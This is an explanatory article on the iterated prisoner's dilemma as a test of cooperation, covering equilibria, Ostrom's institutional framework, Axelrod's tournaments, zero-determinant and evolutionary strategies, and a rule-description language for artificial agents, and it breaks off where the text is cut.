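# The iterated prisoner's dilemma as a test of cooperation, rules and values in artificial agents

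## The game, its repetition and the parts of an action situation

The prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both act selfishly, both end up worse off than if neither had. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised it in 1950 at the RAND Corporation, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story behind the name, in which a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the silent one serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison with early parole. If both stay silent, both receive token sentences on a lesser charge. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play repeatedly, so each can respond to the other's earlier choices. Economists, political scientists and biologists use the iterated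 game to study how cooperation arises among self-interested parties, and computer scientists use it to test artificial agents and the rules that govern them.

### A single round

Stripped of its story, the game has two players, Row and Column, who each choose to cooperate (stay silent) or defect (confess) without seeing the other's choice. Four payoffs define it. A player who defects against a cooperator gets T, the temptation. Two cooperators get R each, the reward, and two defectors get P each, the punishment. A player who cooperates with a defector gets S, the sucker's payoff. Researchers who study rules for artificial agents have set the four at 9, 6, 3 and 0. Row's payoff comes first in each cell:

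| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 6, 6 | 0, 9 |
| **Row defects** | 9, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 6 by cooperating and 9 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. Defection therefore strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives Row a higher payoff whatever Column does. By symmetry, the same holds for Column. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), players need to know only their own payoffs to follow this reasoning, not whether the other player is rational.

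A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is a Nash equilibrium because a player who switched to cooperation would drop from 3 to 0. It is the only one, because in every other outcome at least one player is cooperating and would gain 3 by defecting. An outcome is Pareto optimal if no alternative makes one player better off without making the other worse off. The other three outcomes are Pareto optimal, but the equilibrium is not, because both players would get 6 instead of 3 if they both cooperated.

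The dilemma depends on the order of the payoffs, T > R > P > S. Most work on the iterated game also requires that 2R > T + S, which is met here because 12 > 9. Under this condition, two players earn less by taking turns exploiting each other than by both cooperating every round. Here, taking turns would give each player 9 over two rounds, an average of 4.5 per round, while mutual cooperation would give each player 6 per round.

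With payoffs of 9, 6, 3 and 0, a player who switches from defection to cooperation lowers their own payoff by 3 and raises the other player's by 6, whatever the other does. Many prisoner's dilemmas lack this property. An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy fits the table if we add values to it. Bill and Rose each own a cap worth 3 to its owner and 6 to the other person, and each must decide whether to keep it or give it away. If both keep their caps, they have 3 each; if they swap, 6 each; if only one gives, that person has nothing and the other has 9. Any market that depends on such exchanges needs some way to get both people to give.

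### Many rounds

Repetition may discourage defection, since a player who defects in one round can expect to suffer for it in later rounds. Whether it does depends on what the players know about when the game will end.

Suppose both players know they will play exactly three rounds. In round three, their moves can't affect any later round, so they face the ordinary one-shot game and both defect. They know this in round two, and nothing they do then can change round three, so they defect in round two as well. The same reasoning applies to round one. Each player ends with 9 points, where steady cooperation would have brought 18. This argument is called backward induction, and it works for any known, finite number of rounds. A strategy is a player's complete plan for choosing moves from the history of play, and backward induction shows that permanent defection by both players is the only subgame-perfect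 equilibrium. This means it is the only pair of strategies that are best replies to each other from every point the game could reach, including points that actual play never visits. The argument also holds when the players don't know which round will be last, as long as they share the knowledge that the game cannot go past a certain round, because the induction can start from there.

People do not follow backward induction in long games of fixed length. They play much as they do when the length is open, except in the last few rounds. One explanation is that backward induction, unlike the dominance argument for a single round, requires a great deal of shared certainty. Even after fifty rounds of unbroken cooperation, each player must still expect the other to defect in the next one. David Kreps and colleagues showed in 1982 that two rational players can cooperate until close to the end if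 a player believes there is even a small chance that the other follows tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, such results offer limited reassurance because they make cooperation depend on the players' ignorance or limited ability, and because the same models also have highly uncooperative equilibria.

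The other way out is to remove the known ending. After each round, let the game continue with probability d. (The mathematics is the same if the game never ends and the players discount each later round by a factor d.) Now consider the strategy called grim trigger: cooperate until the other player defects, then defect forever. If both players use it, each expects

R + dR + d²R + … = R / (1 − d).

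A player who defects instead collects T once. The partner defects from then on, the best reply to that is to defect too, and so every later round pays P. The total is

T + dP + d²P + … = T + dP / (1 − d).

Cooperation is at least as good when R / (1 − d) ≥ T + dP / (1 − d). Multiplying through by 1 − d and collecting the terms in d gives

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

With payoffs of 9, 6 and 3, this is 3/6, or 1/2. Defection gains 3 points now and loses 3 points in every round that follows, so it gives no net gain once the players can expect at least one more round on average, which is when d is at least 1/2. The threat of permanent defection is also credible, because once both players are carrying it out, neither can do better by being the only one to return to cooperation.

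Cooperation is then possible but not guaranteed. If d = 0.9 and each player chooses between grim trigger and permanent defection, two grim-trigger players expect 60 points each and two permanent defectors expect 30 each. When the strategies meet, the defector expects 36 and the grim-trigger player 27. Each strategy is therefore the best reply to itself. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, drawing on the philosopher Brian Skyrms, describes this change as turning the prisoner's dilemma into a Stag Hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag together or settle for a hare alone. Players in a Stag Hunt have no reason to betray a partner who will cooperate, but they may not be sure that the partner will.

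A player who always defects is sure of at least 3 per round. By the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it well before anyone published it, any pair of average payoffs that gives both players more than 3, and that some pattern of play can produce, can result from an equilibrium if the players are patient enough, meaning that d is close enough to 1. Mutual cooperation every round is one case. A less attractive one is a repeating cycle in which both players cooperate for two rounds, then Row defects in the third while Column cooperates. Row averages 7 and Column 4. Column accepts this because the alternative is 3 forever, and with grim trigger as the threat, the cycle is an equilibrium once d passes about 0.83.

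So the theorem explains how selfish players could cooperate, but it does not predict that they will. The textbook chapter *Reputation and Repeated Games* argues that neither infinite repetition nor a random end date satisfactorily solves the backward-induction problem. That seems right if the goal is to predict what players will do. But the existence of many equilibria gives someone choosing among rules or strategies a reason to compare them, because the payoffs alone do not determine how well the players will do or how equally they will share.

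### The parts of an action situation

Repeating the game leaves the rules of each round unchanged; the alternative is to change those rules. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how communities manage shared resources such as irrigation systems, developed the Institutional Analysis and Development framework, which provides a useful inventory of what a rule can change. Ostrom defines institutions as the prescriptions people use to organise their recurring dealings with one another. The framework centres on the action situation, in which participants in given positions act and jointly produce outcomes.

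Three outside influences shape an action situation. The physical conditions are the setting and its resources, which for the prisoners include the separate cells. The attributes of the community are facts about the people involved, such as their history together or how much they care about fairness. The third influence is the rules, which Ostrom took to include the unwritten ones that people learn in practice. In the short run a community can change little about its surroundings or its members, so reformers mostly work on the rules.

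Ostrom's early paper *The Elements of an Action Situation* divides the situation itself into seven clusters of variables. Later versions make the available actions a part of their own and join the link between actions and outcomes to the control that participants have over it. A type of rule goes with each part. The iterated prisoner's dilemma fills them in as follows:

| Part | In the iterated prisoner's dilemma | Rules that shape it |
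|---|---|---|
| Participants | Two agents | Boundary rules: who may enter or leave |
| Positions | One, "prisoner", which both agents hold | Position rules: which roles exist |
| Actions | Cooperate or defect, in every round | Choice rules: what each role may, must or must not do |
| Potential outcomes | Four per round, hence 64 possible histories after three rounds | Scope rules: which outcomes are permissible |
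| Control | The two moves together fix the result; neither player does so alone, and chance plays no part | Aggregation rules: how separate choices combine |
| Information | The payoffs and all earlier moves, but not the other's current move | Information rules: who learns what, and when |
| Costs and benefits | 9, 6, 3 or 0 per round, added up | Payoff rules: rewards and penalties |

The inventory is useful because changes to different parts have very different effects, and intuition is a poor guide to which will matter. If the information changes so that Column sees Row's move before choosing, the players are in the situation of David Hume's two farmers, who could each help with the other's harvest but whose corn ripens on different days. Column still earns 3 more by defecting, whatever Row does. Row foresees this and defects, so both still end with 3. If the actions change instead, so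 that either player can opt out of a round and both then receive 4, mutual defection, the worst joint result, is no longer an equilibrium, because a player facing a defector does better to opt out for 4 than to stay for 3. Cooperation does not follow, because a player facing a cooperator still prefers to defect.

The framework itself predicts none of this. Ostrom (2011), in *Background on the Institutional Analysis and Development Framework*, distinguishes a framework, which helps an analyst find the right questions, from a theory, which adds the assumptions needed to explain and predict. Polski and Ostrom likewise recommend the framework as a way of organising analysis that leaves room for more specialised techniques. Game theory is one such technique. It adds an account of how participants choose, and the equilibrium is then the prediction. Other researchers use the framework's elements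 without a game. Morgan, Hashem and colleagues (2023), in *'Team-in-the-loop'*, used the seven types of rule to examine how teams of doctors oversee one another's decisions and what AI systems might disturb. *From Collaboration to Regulation* (2026) applies the same types to the governance of open-source deep learning projects.

### Strategy, rule, norm and value

Discussions of cooperation often confuse four things, including strategies and values. A strategy, such as grim trigger, belongs to a player, who can adopt it without anyone else's agreement. A value is a standard for judging what happens. By the standard of equality, for example, payoffs of 6 each are better than 9 and 0. But mutual defection, at 3 each, is just as equal as mutual cooperation, at 6 each, so a community that cared only about equality would have no reason to prefer cooperation.

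A rule changes the situation for everyone in it. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) gives an example based on Ostrom's observation that lasting institutions punish in steps. A player who defects receives a penalty of λ times k, where λ sets the severity and k reflects that player's record of defections. If λ = 2 and k counts defections including the present one, then under the table's payoffs a first defection is penalised by 2 and still yields 1 more than cooperating, while a second is penalised by 4 and yields 1 less. From the second defection on, cooperation is the better move in any single round. If k shrinks over time, the institution forgives early mistakes.

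On the 9, 6, 3, 0 table, defection always earns exactly 3 more than cooperation, so any penalty above 3 makes cooperation dominant, and a player no longer has to trust the other. Bruns calls such a game Concord, so the paper's description of the result as a coordination game is not quite accurate. A Stag Hunt would require a penalty only on players who exploit a cooperator, for example one that cuts T from 9 to 5 and leaves P at 3.

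A norm is a shared standard of conduct that players can break. "Do not be the first to defect" is a norm if the players expect it of one another, even if the payoffs are unchanged and no official would fine them for breaking it. Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* sorts institutional statements into shared strategies, norms and rules. A shared strategy states who does what, and when. A norm adds that they must, may or must not do it. A rule also specifies what happens to those who disobey. Many computer science papers use "norm" more loosely, to include taxes and outright bans.

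The distinctions matter because the same behaviour can have different causes. Two agents that cooperate for a hundred rounds may both be playing grim trigger, avoiding a fine, or following a norm that neither has considered breaking. Removing the fine would change the behaviour of only those agents that cooperated because of it.

### Why the game became a benchmark

Flood and Dresher looked for a hard test of whether real people would end up at a Nash equilibrium. According to Roth (1993), in *On the Early History of Experimental Economics*, in January 1950 they had two colleagues, the economist Armen Alchian and the mathematician John Williams, play a version of the game with unequal payoffs a hundred times for pennies. At equilibrium, one player would have earned nothing and the other 50 cents. Steady cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. They actually earned 40 and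 65 cents, a little over half of the joint gain that cooperation offered over equilibrium. Flood and Dresher took this as evidence against equilibrium theory, and Flood (1958), in *Some Experimental Games*, suggested adding a "split-the-difference principle" to the usual account.

John Nash thought the experiment was a flawed test of his equilibrium because the hundred rounds formed one long game, with far too much interaction between them to count as separate trials. He granted that permanent defection was the only true equilibrium of that long game. But he also described the strategy now called grim trigger, which he said came very close to equilibrium over a hundred rounds and would be a true equilibrium if the end were indeterminate. He thought nobody could be expected to reason backwards through so many rounds. He was struck by how inefficient the two players had been, and wrote, "One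 would have thought them more rational." He proposed rotating the partners and withholding all results until the end to remove the link between rounds. Flood and Dresher printed his comments but kept their own interpretation.

Experiments soon supported Nash's objection that a small change in procedure could reverse the result. By 1960 several had found little cooperation in the repeated game, although Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa had conjectured that reasonable people would cooperate in it. In *An Empirical Description of the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, Lave (1960) found more cooperation and attributed the difference largely to economists and psychologists using different experimental techniques.

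The literature on the prisoner's dilemma grew quickly, with more than a thousand articles in the 1960s and 1970s. The game attracted researchers partly because the equilibrium move differs from the mutually beneficial one, so a player's choices reveal something about the player. It is also small enough to compute, and its parts can be varied separately. A researcher can hold the payoffs and rules fixed and vary the strategies, as the political scientist Robert Axelrod did in his computer tournaments of the early 1980s. The Action Situation Language, a logic programming language for describing a situation part by part, is meant for varying the rules while holding fixed how the players choose. In a third kind of study, researchers either replace the programmed players with agents that learn or judge the results by a value other than points.

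A comparison of this kind ranks strategies, rules or agents under stated conditions, and the ranking may change if those conditions, including the payoffs, change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites a 2011 study of strategies with short memories, in which the strategies' relative performance depended on the payoffs even among games that all met the condition on taking turns. Scores from two experiments are therefore much easier to compare when both use the same four payoffs.

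## How strategies are tested against one another

A strategy's score in the iterated game depends on its opponent. Always defecting, for example, earns 9 points a round against a player who always cooperates but 3 against a player who also always defects. Researchers therefore usually compare strategies in a round-robin tournament, in which every entrant plays a match against every other.

### The round-robin format

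The organiser of a tournament decides who enters, how long matches last, whether moves are subject to random error and what counts as success. The field often includes a program that moves at random, and each entrant may also play a copy of itself. Matches can have a fixed length, which gives players a reason to defect in the final rounds, or they can end with some probability after each round. Some tournaments add noise, a small chance that a move is switched from cooperation to defection or the reverse. Success usually means total or average points over all matches.

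Under that scoring, a player can come first without winning a match. For example, a permanent defector and two players using tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, might play ten-round matches against one another on the 9, 6, 3, 0 table. The defector scores 9 in the first round of each match and 3 in each of the other nine, for 36 per match and 72 in all. Each tit-for-tat player scores only 27 against the defector but 60 against the other tit-for-tat player, for a total of 87, so the defector comes last despite winning both its matches.

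### Axelrod's two tournaments

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) reported a tournament among 14 programs, most of them from experts in game theory. Axelrod added a fifteenth that cooperated at random half the time, and every program played 200 rounds against each of the others and against a copy of itself. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, so two programs that always cooperated would earn 600 points each, and two that always defected would earn 200 each. Tit for tat, the simplest entry, came from the game theorist Anatol Rapoport and won with an average of 504 points per match. The random program came last with 276.

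Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to defect, or at least not until the closing rounds. The eight nice programs took the first eight places, with averages from 472 to 504 points, while the best of the others averaged 401. Nice programs did well because they scored about 600 points against one another.

Their order among themselves depended heavily on their scores against a few opponents. One was Downing, a program that estimated how likely the other player was to cooperate after each of its own moves, then chose the move with the best expected long-run return. It began by assuming that its moves did not affect the other player's, so it always defected in the first two rounds. Tit for tat's replies soon shifted Downing's estimates towards cooperation, and tit for tat earned 597 points from the match. Grim trigger, entered by the economist James Friedman, responded to the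 opening defections by defecting for the rest of the match and earned 207. Averaged over fifteen matches, that 390-point difference accounts for 26 of the 31 points between the two programs' average scores.

Axelrod also drew a lesson from Joss, a version of tit for tat that defected one time in ten after the other player cooperated. In one match against tit for tat, Joss's first unprovoked defection set off a long echo, with the two programs taking turns to defect. A second one set off another echo, and from then on both defected every round. Joss won by 241 points to 236, but steady cooperation would have given each of them 600.

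Axelrod (1980) reported the second tournament in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. The 62 entrants, from six countries, had the full analysis of the first tournament to learn from but did not know how long any match would last. Tit for tat won again. Fourteen of the top fifteen programs were nice, compared with only one of the bottom fifteen.

A strategy's result can depend heavily on which other strategies are in the tournament. Tit for two tats defects only after two defections in a row, and Axelrod had calculated that it would have won the first tournament. When the biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second, it came twenty-fourth. One reason was Tester, a program that defected at the start and, if its opponent didn't retaliate, settled into defecting every other round. Tester never defected twice in a row, so tit for two tats never retaliated. On the 9, 6,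 3, 0 payoff table, Tester would average 7.5 points a round from that pattern and tit for two tats would average 3, the same as from permanent mutual defection. Tester itself finished forty-sixth because it did badly against programs that retaliated.

Axelrod attributed tit for tat's success to a combination of four properties. It was nice, so it avoided needless conflict. It retaliated at once, which made exploiting it unprofitable, and it forgave after one round, which let cooperation resume. It was also clear, so an opponent could easily work out that cooperating was in its own interest. He also advised players not to envy a partner's score and not to be too clever.

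### How much the winner owed to the design

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015) argue in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* that the advice went further than the evidence supported. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol Rapoport, who submitted the winning program.) They used the match scores from the first tournament to calculate how the fifteen programs would have done in three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Across all 756,756 ways of drawing the groups, tit for tat won 11% of the time. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program, second in the original tournament, won 30%, and Stein and Rapoport's, originally sixth, won 25%.

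The match scores suggest why those two did so well. Each earned 600 points against tit for tat's 595, exactly the scores a program would produce by cooperating for 198 rounds and defecting in the last two. Finals mostly matched nice programs against each other, and a late defection was almost the only thing that could separate their scores. The result therefore shows that tit for tat is vulnerable when everyone knows which round is last. It is a weaker objection to the second tournament, where nobody knew this.

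Rapoport and colleagues also ranked the programs by matches won, although ranking them this way removes the dilemma. Tit for tat came last because it can never outscore the player it copies. Feld, which was eleventh on points, came first with twelve wins.

 A player who cares only about finishing ahead of the partner has no reason to cooperate, and permanent defection never loses a match.

Their point that the winner also depends on the payoffs is harder to dismiss. Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 can't be converted into 9, 6, 3 and 0 by a change of units. Under Axelrod's payoffs, a pair that takes turns exploiting each other earns 83% of what steady cooperation would bring, and a pair stuck in mutual defection earns a third. Under the other payoffs, the pairs earn 75% and a half. Alternating retaliation therefore lowers scores relatively more under the second set of payoffs, while mutual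 defection lowers them relatively less.

Luck also played some part. Axelrod ran the second tournament once, with five matches per pair. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) restored the surviving Fortran programs and reran the tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat won about 63% of the runs, and Otto Borufsen's program, which came third in 1980, won 31%. Borufsen's program played much like tit for tat but had ways of escaping mutual defection and alternating retaliation, and every 25 rounds it checked whether the opponent seemed random or hostile. The original runner-up dropped to twelfth, possibly because the researchers had fixed a bug in its code.

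Players in the rerun cooperated in 75% of moves. Many entrants had read about tit for tat and written programs to cooperate with it. Knight and colleagues then added up to four newcomers from a library of 209 other strategies, in every possible combination. Tit for tat still won 85% of tournaments with one newcomer, 61% with three and 75% with four. But when 1% of moves went wrong, Borufsen's program finished tenth, ahead of tit for tat, and the new winner cooperated slightly less than the average player.

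A fairer test of Axelrod's advice needs many different groups of competing strategies. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) drew about 11,400 random groups of 3 to 195 strategies. Each group played four tournaments: a standard one, one with noise, one with random match endings and one with both. Tit for tat did not reach the top fifteen in any of the four types, and no strategy did well in all of them. DBS, a program built for noisy games, had a median rank of first when up to 10% of moves went wrong, but came only thirteenth in the standard tournaments.

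*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) describes a standard tournament of 176 strategies that was run 50,000 times. Tit for tat never won, and ten of the top fifteen strategies were products of machine learning. Each of these began as a flexible form, such as a lookup table, a small neural network or a finite-state machine (a set of internal states with rules for moving between them), which an algorithm then adjusted to score well against some 170 known strategies. The trained strategies had an advantage because they had already met many of their opponents in training. Still, those trained with noise also ranked highly without it, so they had learned more than how to play in noisy games.

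Glynatsi and colleagues supported part of Axelrod's advice and contradicted the rest. Being nice still helped in long matches without noise. Retaliation helped most in short matches, and generosity in noisy ones. Being clever or slightly envious did not hurt, which fits earlier work showing that the trained strategies cooperated with strong opponents and exploited weak ones. In most types of tournament, the winner cooperated at close to the average rate for the field. That may explain tit for tat's early success, since copying the opponent keeps a player's cooperation rate near the average. Matching the average is less useful as advice, because players do not know it in advance.

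In the largest field in the 2025 study, with 272 strategies, a trained lookup table came first, and trained strategies took eleven of the top sixteen places. Borufsen's program, in sixteenth place, was the best of Axelrod's original entries. Some of the original entries ranked higher when noise was added. The best of them came fifth when 1% of moves went wrong and third when 5% did. Their designers had apparently built in safeguards that were of little use in the friendly field of 1980.

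### Strategies with one round of memory

Some of the best-known strategies are simple enough to write as four numbers. A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. That round has four possible outcomes, so four probabilities of cooperating describe the strategy completely, apart from its opening move. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, uses this notation, with the player's own move first in each pair:

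| Strategy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Grim trigger | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tit for tat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Generous tit for tat | 1 | x | 1 | x |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Generous tit for tat cooperates with probability x after its opponent defects. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 9 or 6 and switches after 3 or 0.

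The strategies differ most after a mistake. Suppose two tit-for-tat players have been cooperating and Row defects by accident. In the next round Column copies the defection while Row copies Column's earlier cooperation. They keep trading roles this way until another mistake interrupts the pattern, and each averages 4.5 a round instead of 6.

Two players using win-stay, lose-shift recover faster. After the accident Row has 9 and stays with defection, while Column has 0 and switches to it. Both then get 3, both switch, and cooperation resumes. The table gives the cost of one mistake for every pairing, with x set at 1/3:

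| Pair | Average rounds lost, counting the mistake |
|---|---|
| Tit for tat with itself | No recovery; 4.5 each per round |
| Generous tit for tat with itself | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift with itself | 2 |
| Tit for tat with generous tit for tat | 5 or 6, depending on who slipped |
| Tit for tat with win-stay, lose-shift | No recovery; 4 each per round |
| Generous tit for tat with win-stay, lose-shift | About 10 |

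A strategy that recovers from accidental defections may also reward deliberate ones. A permanent defector facing generous tit for tat earns 9 with probability x and 3 otherwise. Its average, 3 + 6x, is below the 6 from cooperation only if x is less than 1/2. Against a permanent defector, win-stay, lose-shift alternates between cooperating and defecting, so the defector gets 9 and 3 in turn and averages 6, the same as a cooperator. If the game might end after any round, the defector does strictly better, because the 9 comes first. On the 9, 6, 3, 0 table, win-stay, lose-shift therefore gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate, even though it recovers fastest from its own mistakes.

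### Enforcing a relation between the payoffs

*Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* recounts that in 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved that a player can use certain memory-one strategies to enforce a linear relation between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. Decades of tournaments had not revealed this. Press and Dyson called these strategies zero-determinant, after a step in their proof.

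A simpler explanation of why it works starts with how a player's chance of cooperating changes from one round to the next. The change is the new probability of cooperating minus the player's last move, counted as 1 for cooperation and 0 for defection. Over a long match these changes must average zero, because a rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. If the player makes each change proportional to some combination of the two payoffs, that combination must also average zero.

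Suppose Row wants twice Column's surplus over 3, the payoff from mutual defection. The combination that must average zero is (Row's payoff − 3) − 2 × (Column's payoff − 3). Dividing it by 15 keeps every probability between 0 and 1:

| Last round (Row first) | Row's payoff − 3 | Column's payoff − 3 | Combination | Change in Row's chance of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 3 | −3 | −1/5 |
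| CD | −3 | 6 | −15 | −1 |
| DC | 6 | −3 | 12 | +4/5 |
| DD | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result is the strategy (4/5, 0, 4/5, 0), in which Row defects after Column defects and cooperates four times in five after Column cooperates. If Column always cooperates, Row averages 6.6 and Column 4.8, which are surpluses of 3.6 and 1.8. Column can reduce Row's payoff by cooperating less, but this reduces its own payoff too. Column's best reply is therefore to always cooperate and accept the smaller surplus, which is why Press and Dyson called such strategies extortionate. Joss, which has 9/10 in place of 4/5, is a mild extortioner with these payoffs, and its surplus is 11/8 of its opponent's.

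The same method produces generous strategies if Row measures payoffs against 6, the reward for mutual cooperation, instead of 3. Row can then ensure that its own average payoff falls short of 6 by twice as much as Column's. One strategy that does this on the 9, 6, 3, 0 table is (1, 1/5, 1, 1/5), which is generous tit for tat with x = 1/5. Against this strategy, a permanent defector would earn 4.2 a round and Row would earn 2.4. Tit for tat lies between the two types and enforces equal payoffs.

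### Letting successful strategies spread

A tournament gives every entrant the same weight, however badly it does. In an evolutionary test, successful strategies become more common, so a strategy must eventually do well against other successful ones and against its own copies. After the second tournament, Axelrod ran a simple version in which each program's share of the next generation depended on its score in the current one. Tit for tat led throughout. Harrington was the only program in the top fifteen that was not nice, and its share grew for about two hundred generations. Then the programs it exploited began to die out, and by the thousandth generation it had disappeared too.

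Extortion runs into a similar problem, and the two strategies derived above show how. These are the row strategy's average payoffs per round in long matches:

| | Against the extortioner | Against the generous strategy |
|---|---|---|
| **Extortioner** | 3 | 5 |
| **Generous strategy** | 4 | 6 |

The extortioner beats the generous strategy 5 to 4. But the generous strategy spreads whichever of the two is more common, because against either opponent it earns 1 point more than the extortioner does. Extortioners do worst against one another, since neither concedes and both end up defecting.

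Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that this pattern extends well beyond a single pair of strategies. In all but the smallest populations, generous zero-determinant strategies resisted replacement by other strategies and could replace any uncooperative zero-determinant strategy. In some conditions they also did better than win-stay, lose-shift. Generous strategies have more trouble with permanent defectors. A lone generous player among defectors earns 2.4 a round while the defectors earn 3 from one another, and with the values in this table, the generous strategy spreads only once it makes up more than a quarter of the population.

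An extortioner that could recognise other extortioners would avoid the worst of these losses. *The Art of War* reports a finding by Adami and Hintze that zero-determinant strategies are unstable in general but can be effective when players can identify their opponents and adjust. Longer memory is one way to do this. *Evolution Reinforces Cooperation with the Emergence of Self-Recognition Mechanisms* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2017) tested all pairs of 164 strategies in a Moran process, in which players reproduce in proportion to their payoffs and each newcomer replaces a random member of the population. Strategies with long memories outperformed many simpler ones. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) concluded that strong players can extort weak ones and still cooperate with each other.

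Many evolutionary studies have found that cooperation survives only when its benefit is large relative to what the cooperator gives up. Nowak's 2026 simulations suggest that small populations and rare mutations were partly responsible for this result. In each generation, players earn payoffs by playing one another. Each player then has a small probability, called the mutation rate, of adopting a random new strategy. Otherwise, it compares payoffs with a randomly chosen player and is more likely to copy that player's strategy if that player earned more.

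Nowak looked closely at games in which a player who cooperates gives up 95% of what the partner gains. (On the 9, 6, 3, 0 table, the player gives up half, losing 3 points so that the partner gains 6.) Populations playing these games swung between cooperation and defection. With 1,000 players, strong selection and a mutation rate between 0.5% and 5%, they spent nearly all their time cooperating. More frequent mutation shortened the periods of defection, because strategies resembling tit for tat appeared sooner and could become established in small clusters.

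Mutation also protected cooperation once it was established, but only in the larger populations. Cooperation usually collapses because reciprocating players drift towards forgiving everything, which lets defectors exploit them. A large population with frequent mutation contains a mix of strategies that slows this drift. When Nowak allowed only the sixteen memory-one strategies whose probabilities all lie close to 0 or 1, the process no longer reached full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Intermediate probabilities, such as the occasional forgiveness of generous tit for tat, therefore seem to matter for reaching full cooperation.

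### How people play

How people play has to be tested separately. For their survey *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2018), Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette pooled laboratory experiments on repeated games with random endings. Three simple strategies accounted for most of the play: always defect, grim trigger and tit for tat. People cooperated more when cooperation could be an equilibrium, but cooperation rates were high only when cooperating was the better choice even for someone quite unsure whether their partner would cooperate.

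Those two conditions give different thresholds for the 9, 6, 3, 0 table. Grim trigger can support cooperation once the chance of another round reaches 1/2. But a player who thinks the partner is equally likely to use grim trigger or always defect does better with grim trigger only when that chance is at least 2/3. Between 1/2 and 2/3, cooperation is possible, but a cautious player would avoid it.

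Noise makes people more patient. Drew Fudenberg, David Rand and Anna Dreber, in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), had people play games in which the computer sometimes reversed an intended move. Where cooperation could be an equilibrium, the successful strategies were lenient, meaning that they did not retaliate after a first defection, and many also returned to cooperation after punishing. Tit for two tats is lenient. If both players use it, a single accidental defection disrupts one round of cooperation and triggers no retaliation, although Tester exploited this patience by defecting.

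People also react to how the partner divides the gains. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous co-player. The extortioners outscored every person they met, yet earned less than the generous co-players did. People refused to cooperate fully with the extortioners, even though this lowered their own scores. In the example above, when a person loses 1 point by refusing, the extortioner loses 2.

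A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played long games and knew that their opponent was a computer. After some learning, they cooperated about as much with extortionate programs as with generous ones, and more than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than mutual cooperation would have given them. Perhaps people see little point in punishing a machine for being unfair, or perhaps they needed time to find the reply that earned them the most. Varying the length of the game separately from whether players know they face a computer could distinguish these explanations.

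## Writing the game as a set of institutional rules

A researcher who wants to vary the rules of the game instead of the players has to state the rules precisely enough for a computer to work out what each change does. The Action Situation Language (ASL) makes this possible within Ostrom's framework. Nieves Montes, Nardine Osman and Carles Sierra introduced it in *Enabling Game-Theoretical Analysis of Social Rules* (2021) and gave the full account in *A computational model of Ostrom's Institutional Analysis and Development framework* (2022), with the iterated prisoner's dilemma as their first worked example. A user describes a situation in the language, and a program called the game engine turns the description into a game tree that standard methods can solve. A community could then see a rule's probable effects before adopting it.

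### Three files and eight rules

An ASL description is a program in Prolog, a language in which the programmer states facts and conditional rules and the computer derives what follows from them. The description has three files, one for each of the outside influences in Ostrom's framework. The agents file covers the community and here only names two agents, Alice and Bob. The states file covers the surroundings. It gives both prisoners a starting payoff of 0, sets a round counter to 0 and ends the game when the counter reaches 3. It also lists facts that exclude one another, such as two different payoffs for the same player at the same time.

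The rules file holds the default rules, which are the rules of the unregulated game. There are eight:

| Type | What it settles | Default rules in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Who takes part | Every agent takes part |
| Position | Who holds which role | Every participant is a prisoner |
| Choice | What each role can do | A prisoner can cooperate; a prisoner can defect |
| Control | What the moves lead to | If both players move, the counter goes up by 1; if both cooperate, each gains 6; if both defect, each gains 3; if one cooperates and the other defects, they gain 0 and 9 |

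Each rule has the name of its situation, its type, a priority number and a statement in the form "if, then, where". The "where" part contains extra conditions and arithmetic. The rule for mutual cooperation is roughly "if Alice and Bob both cooperate, then with probability 1 they have new payoffs, where each new payoff is the old one plus 6".

Ostrom's framework has seven types of rule and ASL has four. ASL's control rules cover three of Ostrom's types, because they determine how separate moves combine, which outcomes can occur and what each player gets. ASL has no counterpart to Ostrom's information rules. Strategies such as tit for tat do not go in the rules file either, because they belong to the players.

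### From the rules to a tree

The engine builds the game in a fixed order:

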